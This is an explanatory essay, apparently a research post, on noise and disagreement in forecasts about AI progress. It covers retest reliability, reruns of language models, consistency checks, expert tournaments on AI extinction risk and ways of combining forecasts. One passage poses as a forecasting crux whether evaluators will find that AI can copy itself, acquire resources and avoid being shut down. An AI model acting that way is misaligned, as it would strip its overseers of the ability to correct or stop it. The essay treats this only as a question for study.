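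Such a calculation assumes that opinions drift at a steady rate, but AI news arrives in bursts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey wave that closed on June 10, 2026, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would have given anyone who answered again in July a strong reason to change their forecast.

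News can even arrive while a wave is open. On May 8, 2026, three days before the eighth wave closed, the research organization METR published a result for the AI model Mythos on its test of how long a software task AI can complete. The result was already within the range that the median panelists in that wave predicted for the end of the year. Panelists who answered on May 10 could have known this, unlike those who answered in April. An analysis of noise should therefore account for the day each person answered.

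The best questions for a retest are those that a month of news should hardly affect. The wave of June and July 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, included a question about American life expectancy in 2100. The median expert forecast 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If a panelist's forecast for rapid progress were 95 in July and 88 in August, the difference would be almost entirely noise. Asking experts the same question twice within weeks may annoy them, and they may remember their first answer, but mixing a few old questions with new ones would reduce both problems.

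Repeated answers would also help the institute, which hopes to identify the panelists who are most accurate on questions that settle soon, such as benchmark scores, and then look at what they believe about other topics. Milestone dates had almost no relationship to HLMI dates in the 2019 survey, so the most accurate panelists may disagree with each other about AGI as much as everyone else does. If the institute knew how reliable both kinds of forecast were, it could tell whether noise was hiding a relationship between them.

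## Running one language model many times on the same question

People who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer or see relevant news in between. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid these problems. Each request starts afresh, so an earlier answer has no effect unless the researcher includes it in the prompt. A researcher can send the same text a hundred times in an hour and limit web searches to pages published before a chosen date. Differences between the answers then come almost entirely from chance.

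Language models produce text a word or part of a word at a time, usually picking at random among the likely continuations, so two runs on the same question can bring up different considerations and end with different probabilities. This rerun noise is the model's version of occasion noise. A setting called temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely continuation. Lowering it to near zero makes the answers almost identical, which removes most rerun noise but gives the model no more information to forecast with.

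Reruns also need to be close together in time. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) warn in *CFOs Meet LLMs* that a company can change the model behind a name such as "gpt-5.4" without notice. A rerun a few months later may therefore come from a different model.

### How far reruns differ

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a forecasting system on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The system estimates a starting probability, using a formula where one applies, then raises or lowers the odds for each relevant piece of news. They ran the whole system, including its web searches, five times on each of 50 Polymarket events. The standard deviation between runs averaged 4.1 percentage points (3.9 with a smaller model) and was below 10 points for about 95% of the events.

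That is much less variation than the 11 to 16 points for people guessing percentages, but consistency was fairly easy here because the questions in the main evaluation all closed within a week and 92% of the forecasts about stock prices used the same type of formula. The reasons behind the forecasts were less consistent. When several runs cited the same piece of news in different words, they disagreed in about one case in eight on whether it made the event more or less likely.

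Graham and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They ran this three times for each of 6,075 real responses to a quarterly survey. About 96% of the variance in the ratings was between survey responses and 4% was between runs, which gives a reliability of 0.96. The human retests had reliabilities of 0.5 to 0.7.

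The prompts partly explain this. If a CFO had answered the survey in the previous three years, the prompt listed those scores and included an instruction to rely heavily on them. It also included the model's earlier forecasts for that person. All three runs received the same list, so a mistake in an earlier forecast could affect all of them without making them disagree.

The responses also cover 23 years of booms and recessions, and that variety raises the reliability. For CFOs without earlier answers, the model's scores within a calendar quarter were only about 25% as spread out as the real ones. If the noise was as large for these CFOs as for the rest, the reliability of a single run within this group would be a little under 0.6, which is about what people achieve.

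Other studies don't publish the spread between runs, but they do give the error of one run and of several runs combined. The formula for two guesses extends to any number of runs, m:

noise variance = m/(m − 1) × (average error of one run − error of the average of m runs)

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-OSS-120b about each of 965 news events five times, giving it the same news summaries each time. They did the same with copies of the model they had trained to give accurate probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the web and combines ten runs. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.1 with web search ten times on each of 1,587 questions. The errors in the table are Brier scores, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

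| Forecaster | Runs combined | Error of one run | Error of the combination | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, from Turtel and colleagues | 5 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 10 points |
| The same model, trained with the Brier score | 5 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 7 points |
| *AIA Forecaster* | 10 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 7 points |
| GPT-5.1 with search, from Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.152 | 0.142 | 11 points |

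The first two rows are approximate because Turtel and his colleagues combined runs by taking the median. Still, noise of 7 to 11 points is about twice what Cao and her colleagues measured. Part of the difference arises because Cao and her colleagues averaged the standard deviations of the 50 events, while the formula averages variances, which gives more weight to a few very unstable questions. The questions about news events were also about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead rather than a few days ahead.

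How researchers set up a model can matter more than the luck of one run. Cao and colleagues show what four systems answered when asked whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. Their own system gave 19%, and the others gave 43%, 45% and 75%. The systems that answered 19% and 43% both ran on GPT-5.4, and the gap between them is about six times the average standard deviation between reruns. They had found slightly different recent prices, so some of the gap is information. (The stock closed below $300, and the researchers presumably chose an example that suited their system.)

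### Asking the same thing in other words

A rerun repeats the wording exactly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, checking whether a model's answers to logically related questions are consistent. For example, a model might give a 50% chance that one candidate will win an election and a 70% chance that someone else will, when the two should add up to 100%. They measured the inconsistency by the arbitrage profit that someone could make by betting against the model at those odds.

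A model failed a check if the profit from betting against its forecasts was at least as large as for forecasts of 50% on an event and 60% on its opposite. For two wordings of one question, that threshold is a gap of about 10 points near 50%, but only the gap between 1% and 4% for an unlikely event. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the checks on negated questions and 56% of those on paraphrased questions.

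The conditional checks test whether forecasts follow a rule of probability. For example, the chance that a bill passes the House, multiplied by the chance that it passes the Senate if it has passed the House, should equal the chance that it passes both. o1-mini failed 41% of these checks on questions from forecasting sites and 66% on questions written from news articles.

Rerun noise alone can make a model fail the paraphrase check, because the model answers each question in a separate request. If each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 7 points, the gap between two answers has a standard deviation of about 10. A model with no other inconsistency would then fail about a third of the time on questions near 50%.

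The newer study by Yuan and colleagues lets us estimate how much of the inconsistency is noise. In their test, GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to 22 points more or less than 100%. Averaging ten runs of every question cut violations of such adding-up rules by 42%. Ten runs should remove 90% of independent noise, so noise accounts for a little under half of the violations. The rest comes from answers that are steady across runs but contradict each other. For example, a model might give 60% to both an event and its opposite in every run. It would have no rerun noise, but at least one of its forecasts would have to be wrong.

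*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 study of models' forecasts on prediction-market questions, seems to contradict this. It concludes that most models already understand related questions and are robust to changes in the prompt. But it tested robustness by checking whether calibration stayed the same, and the calibration of a set of forecasts can stay the same while the individual forecasts change. It is also easier for a model to understand that two events exclude each other than to give them compatible probabilities in separate requests.

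Outside forecasting, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) measured how prompt wording affects a model that labels data for business research. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 17 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. If forecasts are even roughly as sensitive to wording, the variation between reruns of one prompt greatly understates how arbitrary its answer is.

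Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Among the models that Paleka and his colleagues tested, the ones that did better on the conditional checks also tended to forecast better, with a correlation as high as 0.92. But they tested few models, and better models may just be better at both. When they adjusted a small model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. In the comparison by Yuan and her colleagues, a language model that hadn't been trained for the task made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. Their own method, a trained model that also read the reasoning behind each forecast, reduced the error by 9%, compared with 3% without the reasoning.

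### Errors that reruns share

The CFO study shows that runs can agree closely without being accurate. The three runs agreed almost perfectly, but the model's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the CFOs' actual answers. Some of the unexplained variance is noise in the CFOs' own answers. If those answers had a reliability of 0.6, even someone who knew each CFO's settled opinion could explain only 60% of the variance, still well above the model's 27%.

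Turtel and his colleagues, including Satopää, applied the BIN model to their forecasters. In all five versions of the training, the largest source of improvement was reduced bias. For the version trained with the Brier score, lower bias reduced the estimated error by 5.8%, more information by 3.7% and less noise by only 0.4%. In the IARPA tournament, by contrast, training people had helped mainly by reducing their noise. Rerunning the untrained model would not have revealed its bias, the largest fault that training corrected.

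Adding models from other companies may help little, because their errors may be similar too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors (probability minus outcome) averaged 0.77. When errors have a correlation of r, averaging n equally accurate models is equivalent to averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 1.3.

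This overstates the models' shared faults, because all forecasters miss what is unpredictable. Suppose several people forecast fair coin flips and all answer close to 50%, each with a small independent error. On every flip they all miss the outcome by about 50 points in the same direction, so the correlation between their misses is nearly 1, even though their forecasts are nearly as good as possible.

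All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 points, which is better evidence that they share faults. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, so the models missed much that was predictable. They were given only the text of each question, so part of what they shared was a lack of news. They are also old models, and the training data for some of them probably included the outcomes of some questions.

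*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the coin-flip problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Pairs from the same developer did this more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. If the same is true of forecasts, agreement between two leading models may be weaker evidence than it looks, because their mistakes are more alike.

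### Reruns on questions about AI progress

None of these rerun studies reports separate results for questions about AI progress. Their questions come from the news, markets and economic surveys, and most closed within weeks or months. Paleka and his colleagues also built 3,000 consistency checks from questions that settle by 2028, to test models on forecasts that nobody can score yet. The forecasts about colds and a US–China treaty were longer-range, but that study compared two companies' programs without rerunning either.

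The closest evidence concerns science in general. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models when particular scientific advances would become public. Every model's dates were too late, with a median error of four months for the best model and more than two years for GPT-4o. Most of the predicted dates also fell on a few specific days. A model that defaults to the same date will look very consistent across runs, and several such models can agree with each other while all being late. Todd found that human forecasters have made the same kind of error about AI.

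Measuring the noise in language models' forecasts of AI progress would be cheap. Researchers could write 20 questions, including one about HLMI, word each in five ways, and ask five models each version ten times, for a total of 5,000 forecasts. All the models should get the same folder of documents instead of searching the web. The spread between runs of the same model on the same wording would measure rerun noise, and comparing wordings and models would show how much each affects the forecasts.

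Rerun noise would probably be larger than the 4 points that Cao and her colleagues found, because no formula gives a starting probability for HLMI as one does for a stock price. But the spread could be misleadingly small if the model repeats dates from the AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus, which are easy to find. Running the experiment with and without those forecasts in the folder would show how much of the agreement comes from copying, although the model may also have seen them in training.

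## Disagreement about AI that noise does not explain

A language model's answers differ between runs because of chance, but it is less clear why people's forecasts about AI differ. If most of the difference were noise, it should shrink after people have spent months checking their figures and hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, both times with forecasts of AI causing human extinction or something close to it.

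### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction, more than the 80 it reports.) Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and written reasons after discussion. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the organizers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast.

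The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially moved the other's views through discussion. Even among the most active participants, few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

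The gap between the two extinction medians is 2.1 in log-odds, too large for noise to explain. If each answer had a noise standard deviation of 0.71, as in the earlier worked example, the median answer of the 29 AI experts who responded would have a noise standard deviation of about 0.17.

The difference may still come partly from who took part. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives AI risk a lot of attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different set of experts might have given a lower median. The original median would then be a poor guide to what experts in general believe, though this would not make the original experts' opinions noisy.

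People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Independent random errors would not produce this correlation, so it suggests lasting differences between people. Some of these differences may be only in what people mean by a small percentage.

Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little risk that an embarrassing outcome would prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

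Results on the short-range questions have not settled whether superforecasters or experts are right. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Across 38 questions that resolved by the middle of 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

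Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. Others had wanted video calls, which the institute included in its next study.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried researchers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population tiny or extremely poor for a million years. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

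Skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, during which they had to summarize each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap in log-odds from 5.8 to 5.3. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, so they were reacting to news rather than to the skeptics. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents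 on joint studies, only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. For example, a participant might give catastrophe a 25% chance and some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chances that the event does or doesn't happen, the two forecasts average 25%, as consistency requires.

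Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

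Skeptics could not have expected their forecasts to change much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%. One skeptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, so they concluded that it was already too low and raised it tenfold.

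The two groups also had different cruxes. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether economic growth would become explosive by 2070. For the skeptics it was whether superforecasters would come to see the risk as at least 5%. (The researchers checked these rankings by resampling the participants, and most of the order among the skeptics' questions turned out to be chance.)

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The skeptics thought that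 the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. We would expect these differences of theory to reappear if the questions were asked again.

### A retest hidden in the follow-up

Rosenberg and colleagues list each person's first and last forecast, so I can apply the pair formula. The table shows standard deviations in log-odds. For the reliability, I use the variance between people, averaged over the two rounds. I leave out one skeptic throughout because their first answer contained a typing error.

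| Group | People | Noise | Spread between people | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 11 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Skeptics | 10 | 1.18 | 3.58 | 0.89 |
| Skeptics without the largest change | 9 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.85 |

The skeptic who raised their forecast tenfold made the largest change. They later raised it tenfold again, to one in a million, after arguing with themselves about the number of zeros, and they wrote that they did this "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The first increase had a reason behind it, but the second is a clear case of occasion noise.

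It matters that reliability is calculated separately for each group, because the researchers chose the groups for disagreeing with each other. Combining them would greatly increase the spread between people and push the reliability close to 1. Even so, the figures in the table are probably too high, because participants revised their earlier forecasts instead of answering afresh, and six of the 22 changed nothing. But some of the changes were responses to news or arguments rather than noise, which makes the reliability look lower. The estimates of noise are also very imprecise because the groups are so small.

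Comparing the two studies gives better evidence of stability. In the tournament, all 11 skeptics put the probability of extinction below 1%. When the follow-up began about six months later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, nine of them still gave less than 1%, even though the new question also covered collapse.

### Half uncertainty and half disagreement

The people in these two studies are unusual, and the follow-up was designed to include extreme views. LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, shows how the spread divides among a broader group of experts. On many questions, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three figures, combine all the curves into one distribution and split its variance:

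total variance = average variance of each person's curve + variance of the curves' means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average variance of their probability distributions is 25. Their means are each 5 points from the midpoint of 15%, so the variance of the means is also 25. Personal uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total variance of 50.

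The result for the real panel is very similar. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the variance to personal uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. The split varies by question and date. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist with, personal uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The split also depends on the shape of the fitted curves, because panelists gave no percentiles below their 25th or above their 75th.

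The 49% is the width of people's own distributions, and it would not change if every expert gave the same answers each time they were asked. The 51% mixes noise with stable disagreement, so it doesn't measure noise either. If the two experts in the example swapped forecasts next week, the split would still be half and half, although neither would have a settled opinion.

For the American public, personal uncertainty made up only 37% of the variance. Noise could cause this, since random errors push people's central forecasts apart without making anyone's stated range much wider. Overconfidence would have the same effect, because it makes people's ranges too narrow. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single round of answers.

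### How much of the disagreement is noise

Noise's share of the disagreement is one minus the reliability. The institute has not published a reliability for any of LEAP's questions, so the table uses three values from other studies. The low value comes from the AI researchers who judged HLMI's effects in 2016 and again in 2019, and the high value comes from the follow-up to the tournament. The middle value comes from other fields, specifically the casino guesses and students' earnings expectations.

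| Reliability | Noise as a share of disagreement | Noise as a share of total variance | Stable disagreement as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 46% |

Personal uncertainty is 49% of the total in every row. The low reliability is probably too low for LEAP, because the researchers had three years to change their minds for good reasons. The high one is probably too high, because it comes from people who had spent dozens of hours on one question, whereas LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes on each. The middle row is therefore the best guess, although nobody has checked whether judgments about AI are as reliable as guesses about a champagne glass.

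Removing the noise would not bring the experts much closer together. A quarter of them expected AI to assist with 9% of work hours or less in 2030, and a quarter expected 30% or more. Removing noise reduces the standard deviation between people only by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability. Assuming a normal distribution in log-odds, the middle half of experts would range from 11% to 25% with a reliability of 0.43, from 10% to 27% with 0.6, and from 9% to 29% with 0.9. Even with the lowest of these reliabilities, the top quarter of experts would expect AI to assist with more than twice as many work hours as the bottom quarter would.

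The calculation assumes that reliability is the same for every question, but it probably varies. Experts may have firm views on how fast benchmark scores will rise and hardly any on drug sales in 2040, so noise could make up most of the disagreement on one question and very little on another.

### Correcting for links that noise hides

If much of the disagreement is stable, forecasters' professions probably explain little of it. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

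Noise makes real differences harder to find. If the settled opinions of economists and computer scientists differ by 0.3 standard deviations and reliability is 0.6, noise widens the spread of answers within each group, so the difference shrinks to 0.23 standard deviations of those answers. A comparison of two groups of 70 people would then detect it about 28% of the time, compared with 43% without noise. LEAP's result rules out large differences between professions, but small ones could have gone undetected.

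Noise weakens correlations for the same reason. It leaves the covariance between two quantities unchanged if the errors are unrelated, but it increases the variance of each. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities undoes this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For instance, if forecasts of HLMI and extinction have an observed correlation of 0.3, and both have a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Correlations with facts about people's backgrounds need less correction, because people report those facts with hardly any error. If going to an effective altruism meetup had a correlation of 0.3 with extinction forecasts, we would correct only for the noise in the forecasts, which gives 0.3/√0.6, or about 0.39.

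Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to grade the written reasons behind more than 55,000 forecasts from the IARPA tournament, looking for 60 patterns such as the use of statistics or signs of bias. The combined grade for a single explanation had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of that forecast. When they averaged the grades and the accuracy over all of a person's questions in a season, the correlation was 0.51. Averaging cancels random error in the grades and the forecasts, as well as much of the luck in how events turn out.

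The correction also helps in interpreting findings of no relationship. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Noise would not change a true correlation of zero, but an estimate from 169 people has a margin of error of about ±0.15, and correcting for noise widens that margin. With a reliability of 0.4 for the accuracy scores (an invented figure) and 0.6 for the risk forecasts, it becomes ±0.31. The true correlation could then be moderate in either direction.

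If the reliability estimates are too low, the correction can produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed correlation of 0.5 and two reliabilities of 0.4 give 1.25. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two quantities are unrelated. Someone who answers questions about AI, nuclear war and disease in one sitting while feeling pessimistic may give figures that are too high for all three. The observed correlation would then be too strong, and the correction would make it even stronger.

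### Positions that people have memorized

A stable answer may not reflect the forecaster's own judgment. An AI researcher who has told friends for years that the chance of doom is 10% will say 10% next month, even if they took the figure from colleagues and never worked it out. A retest can't distinguish this researcher from one who reasons carefully and reaches the same answer twice.

The follow-up contains some evidence for this objection. One skeptic worked through a series of questions that break the risk into steps and got a probability about a hundred times lower than the forecast they had been giving, but lowered that forecast only from 0.2% to 0.1%. A steady forecast so far from the person's own calculation can't be a summary of it. Another skeptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its peers change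 their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably sensible, since a change of mind by people one trusts is a sign of new evidence, but they can't rule out conformity.

Still, memory doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. Few participants probably had a figure ready for when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world, yet the groups' medians were 405 years apart. The groups' differences also fit the reasons they gave. The skeptics thought AI was much more likely to kill most people than to kill nearly everyone, which is consistent with their argument that killing everyone is hard. But a community can pass on a whole theory as well as a number, so this consistency doesn't prove that the members reached their views independently.

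LEAP partly tests the influence of one such community, effective altruism. Of its respondents, 28% had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of the people invited. Giving these respondents less weight, to match their share of the invitations, hardly changed the panel's overall forecasts. But this check covers the panel's typical forecast, so it doesn't show how many of the people at the extremes got their figures from others.

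Researchers could test for memorized figures by asking for the same opinion in two forms. Experts would give their overall probability of an AI catastrophe and separate probabilities for the steps that lead to it, such as someone building a sufficiently capable system and people failing to control it. They would do both again a month later. If the overall figure stayed the same while the product of the step probabilities changed, the stability would come from memory, and the underlying judgment would be noisier than an ordinary retest shows.

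## Combining AI forecasts when part of the spread is noise

The best way to combine many AI forecasts into a few numbers depends on why the forecasts differ. If the differences are noise, the average is better than almost any single forecast. If forecasters know different things or hold different theories, averaging can lose what they know or produce a figure that none of them believes.

### More people or more answers

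Suppose n people from a larger population each answer a question k times. If their errors are independent, their average varies around the population's mean opinion with this variance:

variance of the average = stable variance / n + noise variance / (n × k)

Asking the same people again reduces only the second term. In the earlier worked example, the stable variance was 1.75 and the noise variance 0.5, both in squared log-odds. If 50 experts answer once, the variance of their average is 0.045. If the same 50 answer twice, it is 0.040, and if 100 experts answer once, it is 0.0225. Both alternatives take 100 answers, but adding 50 new experts halves the variance, while asking the first 50 again cuts it by only a ninth. Even unlimited answers from the first 50 would reduce it only to 0.035, about the same as one answer each from 64 people.

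In the example, a second answer from each person is worth buying if recruiting a new person costs more than seven times as much as getting another answer from someone already recruited. This threshold is twice the ratio of stable variance to noise variance, so it falls to three when reliability is 0.6. Recruiting leading AI researchers might well cost that much more, since most of them ignore survey invitations.

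Surveying the same people again is also better for measuring change. If no opinions have changed, the difference between the average forecasts of the same 50 experts in two rounds has a variance of 0.02. With 50 new experts in the second round, the variance is 0.09, because the two groups also differ in their settled opinions.

The formula leaves out errors that people share. If everyone's answer contains the same random error with a variance of 0.2, that 0.2 remains however many people answer. Going from 100 experts to 1,000 then reduces the total variance only from 0.2225 to 0.2023.

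### What different methods remove

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the BIN model to find out why combined forecasts from the IARPA tournament were more accurate than individual ones. They compared the following methods, among others:

| Method | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | Adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people | Less noise, but slightly more bias and less information |
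| Median | Takes the middle answer | Less noise, with little added bias |
| Probit average | Averages on a stretched scale much like log-odds, then converts back | Less noise, with bias and information nearly unchanged |
| Bayesian method | Estimates how much disagreement is noise and how much is information | Less noise, less bias and more information |
| Prediction market | People trade contracts | Less noise, less bias and the most added information |

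Averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but added bias and lost information offset about 0.02 of this gain. Larger crowds improved the averages only a little, almost entirely by removing more noise. For superforecasters, the methods that needed no record of past accuracy performed about equally well, which suggests that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was noise.

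Averaging forecasts loses information because it treats all disagreement as error. Suppose one person sees the first of two coin flips land heads and another sees the second land heads. Each gives a 50% chance that both are heads. Together they know that both are, but any average of their answers is still 50%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that if forecasters use different information accurately, a method whose result always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts can't combine that information fully.

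The Bayesian method avoids this limit, but it can treat noise as information because it assumes that at least some of the disagreement comes from people knowing different things. When nearly all the forecasters had worked in the same team and shared what they knew, this assumption was wrong and the method did worse than the probit average.

For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates to reduce their bias and then averaging their probits to reduce noise. They reason that people are "roughly equally ignorant about far-off futures", so there is little separate information to combine. But their longest-range forecasts were made about 60 days before the outcome, and the base rate for AI is in dispute. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried participants started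 from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Choosing one base rate for both groups would therefore largely mean siding with one of them.

### How noise raises small probabilities

Averaging probabilities doesn't cancel noise near 0% or 100%. Suppose someone's settled belief is that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and the noise in their answers has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. An error of +1 turns 1% into 2.7%, and an error of −1 turns it into 0.37%. The upward error is larger in percentage points, so the two answers average 1.5%. If the errors are normally distributed, the average over all of them is about 1.6%, but the median is still 1%.

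Random errors in individual answers bias the average upward, and adding people doesn't fix this. A thousand people who all believe 1% and have this much noise would also average 1.6%. For small probabilities, noise multiplies the average by roughly e^(noise variance/2). A noise standard deviation of 0.71 raises the average by 28%, and a standard deviation of 1.18, the previous section's estimate for the skeptics, doubles it.

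Some of the apparent overconfidence in people's judgments has the same cause. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) considers two seemingly contradictory findings. Researchers found people's estimates too close to the middle when they grouped events by objective probability, but too extreme when they grouped events by the probability people had stated. Random error can produce both results from the same well-calibrated beliefs.

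For example, suppose a group's settled beliefs are centered on 1%, and noise spreads their answers as much as stable disagreement does. Their answers average more than 1%, but the typical person who answers 0.1% has a settled belief of about 0.3%, because an answer that low usually includes a downward error. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) disputes how much of the evidence for overconfidence this effect explains. Either way, an analyst needs an estimate of the noise before concluding that extreme answers show bad judgment.

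In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 16.2% and the median was 5%. A normal distribution in log-odds with that mean and median has a standard deviation of about 2.4. If 40% of the variance is noise, the middle estimate from the previous section, removing the noise would lower the mean to about 12% and leave the median at 5%. Noise could therefore account for roughly a third of the gap between the mean and the median, and the rest would reflect real disagreement among the researchers. This estimate is rough because many of the answers were round numbers and didn't follow a smooth curve.

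### Moving the average away from 50%

Extremizing means moving an averaged probability further from 50%. The most common formula multiplies its log-odds by a factor a:

extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) justifies this adjustment in two ways. First, random error pushes an average probability toward 50%, as in the example of the 1% belief. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of log-odds.

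Second, each forecaster allows for how little they know, but the group knows more than any one member. Suppose five people each have a separate piece of evidence that would justify moving from 50% to 70%. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 five times, which gives nearly 99%. The mean, the median and the average of log-odds all give 70%, which is far too cautious. But if all five are relying on the same report, 70% is correct. The average log-odds should be multiplied by 5 in the first case and by 1 in the second, even though the forecasts are the same in both.

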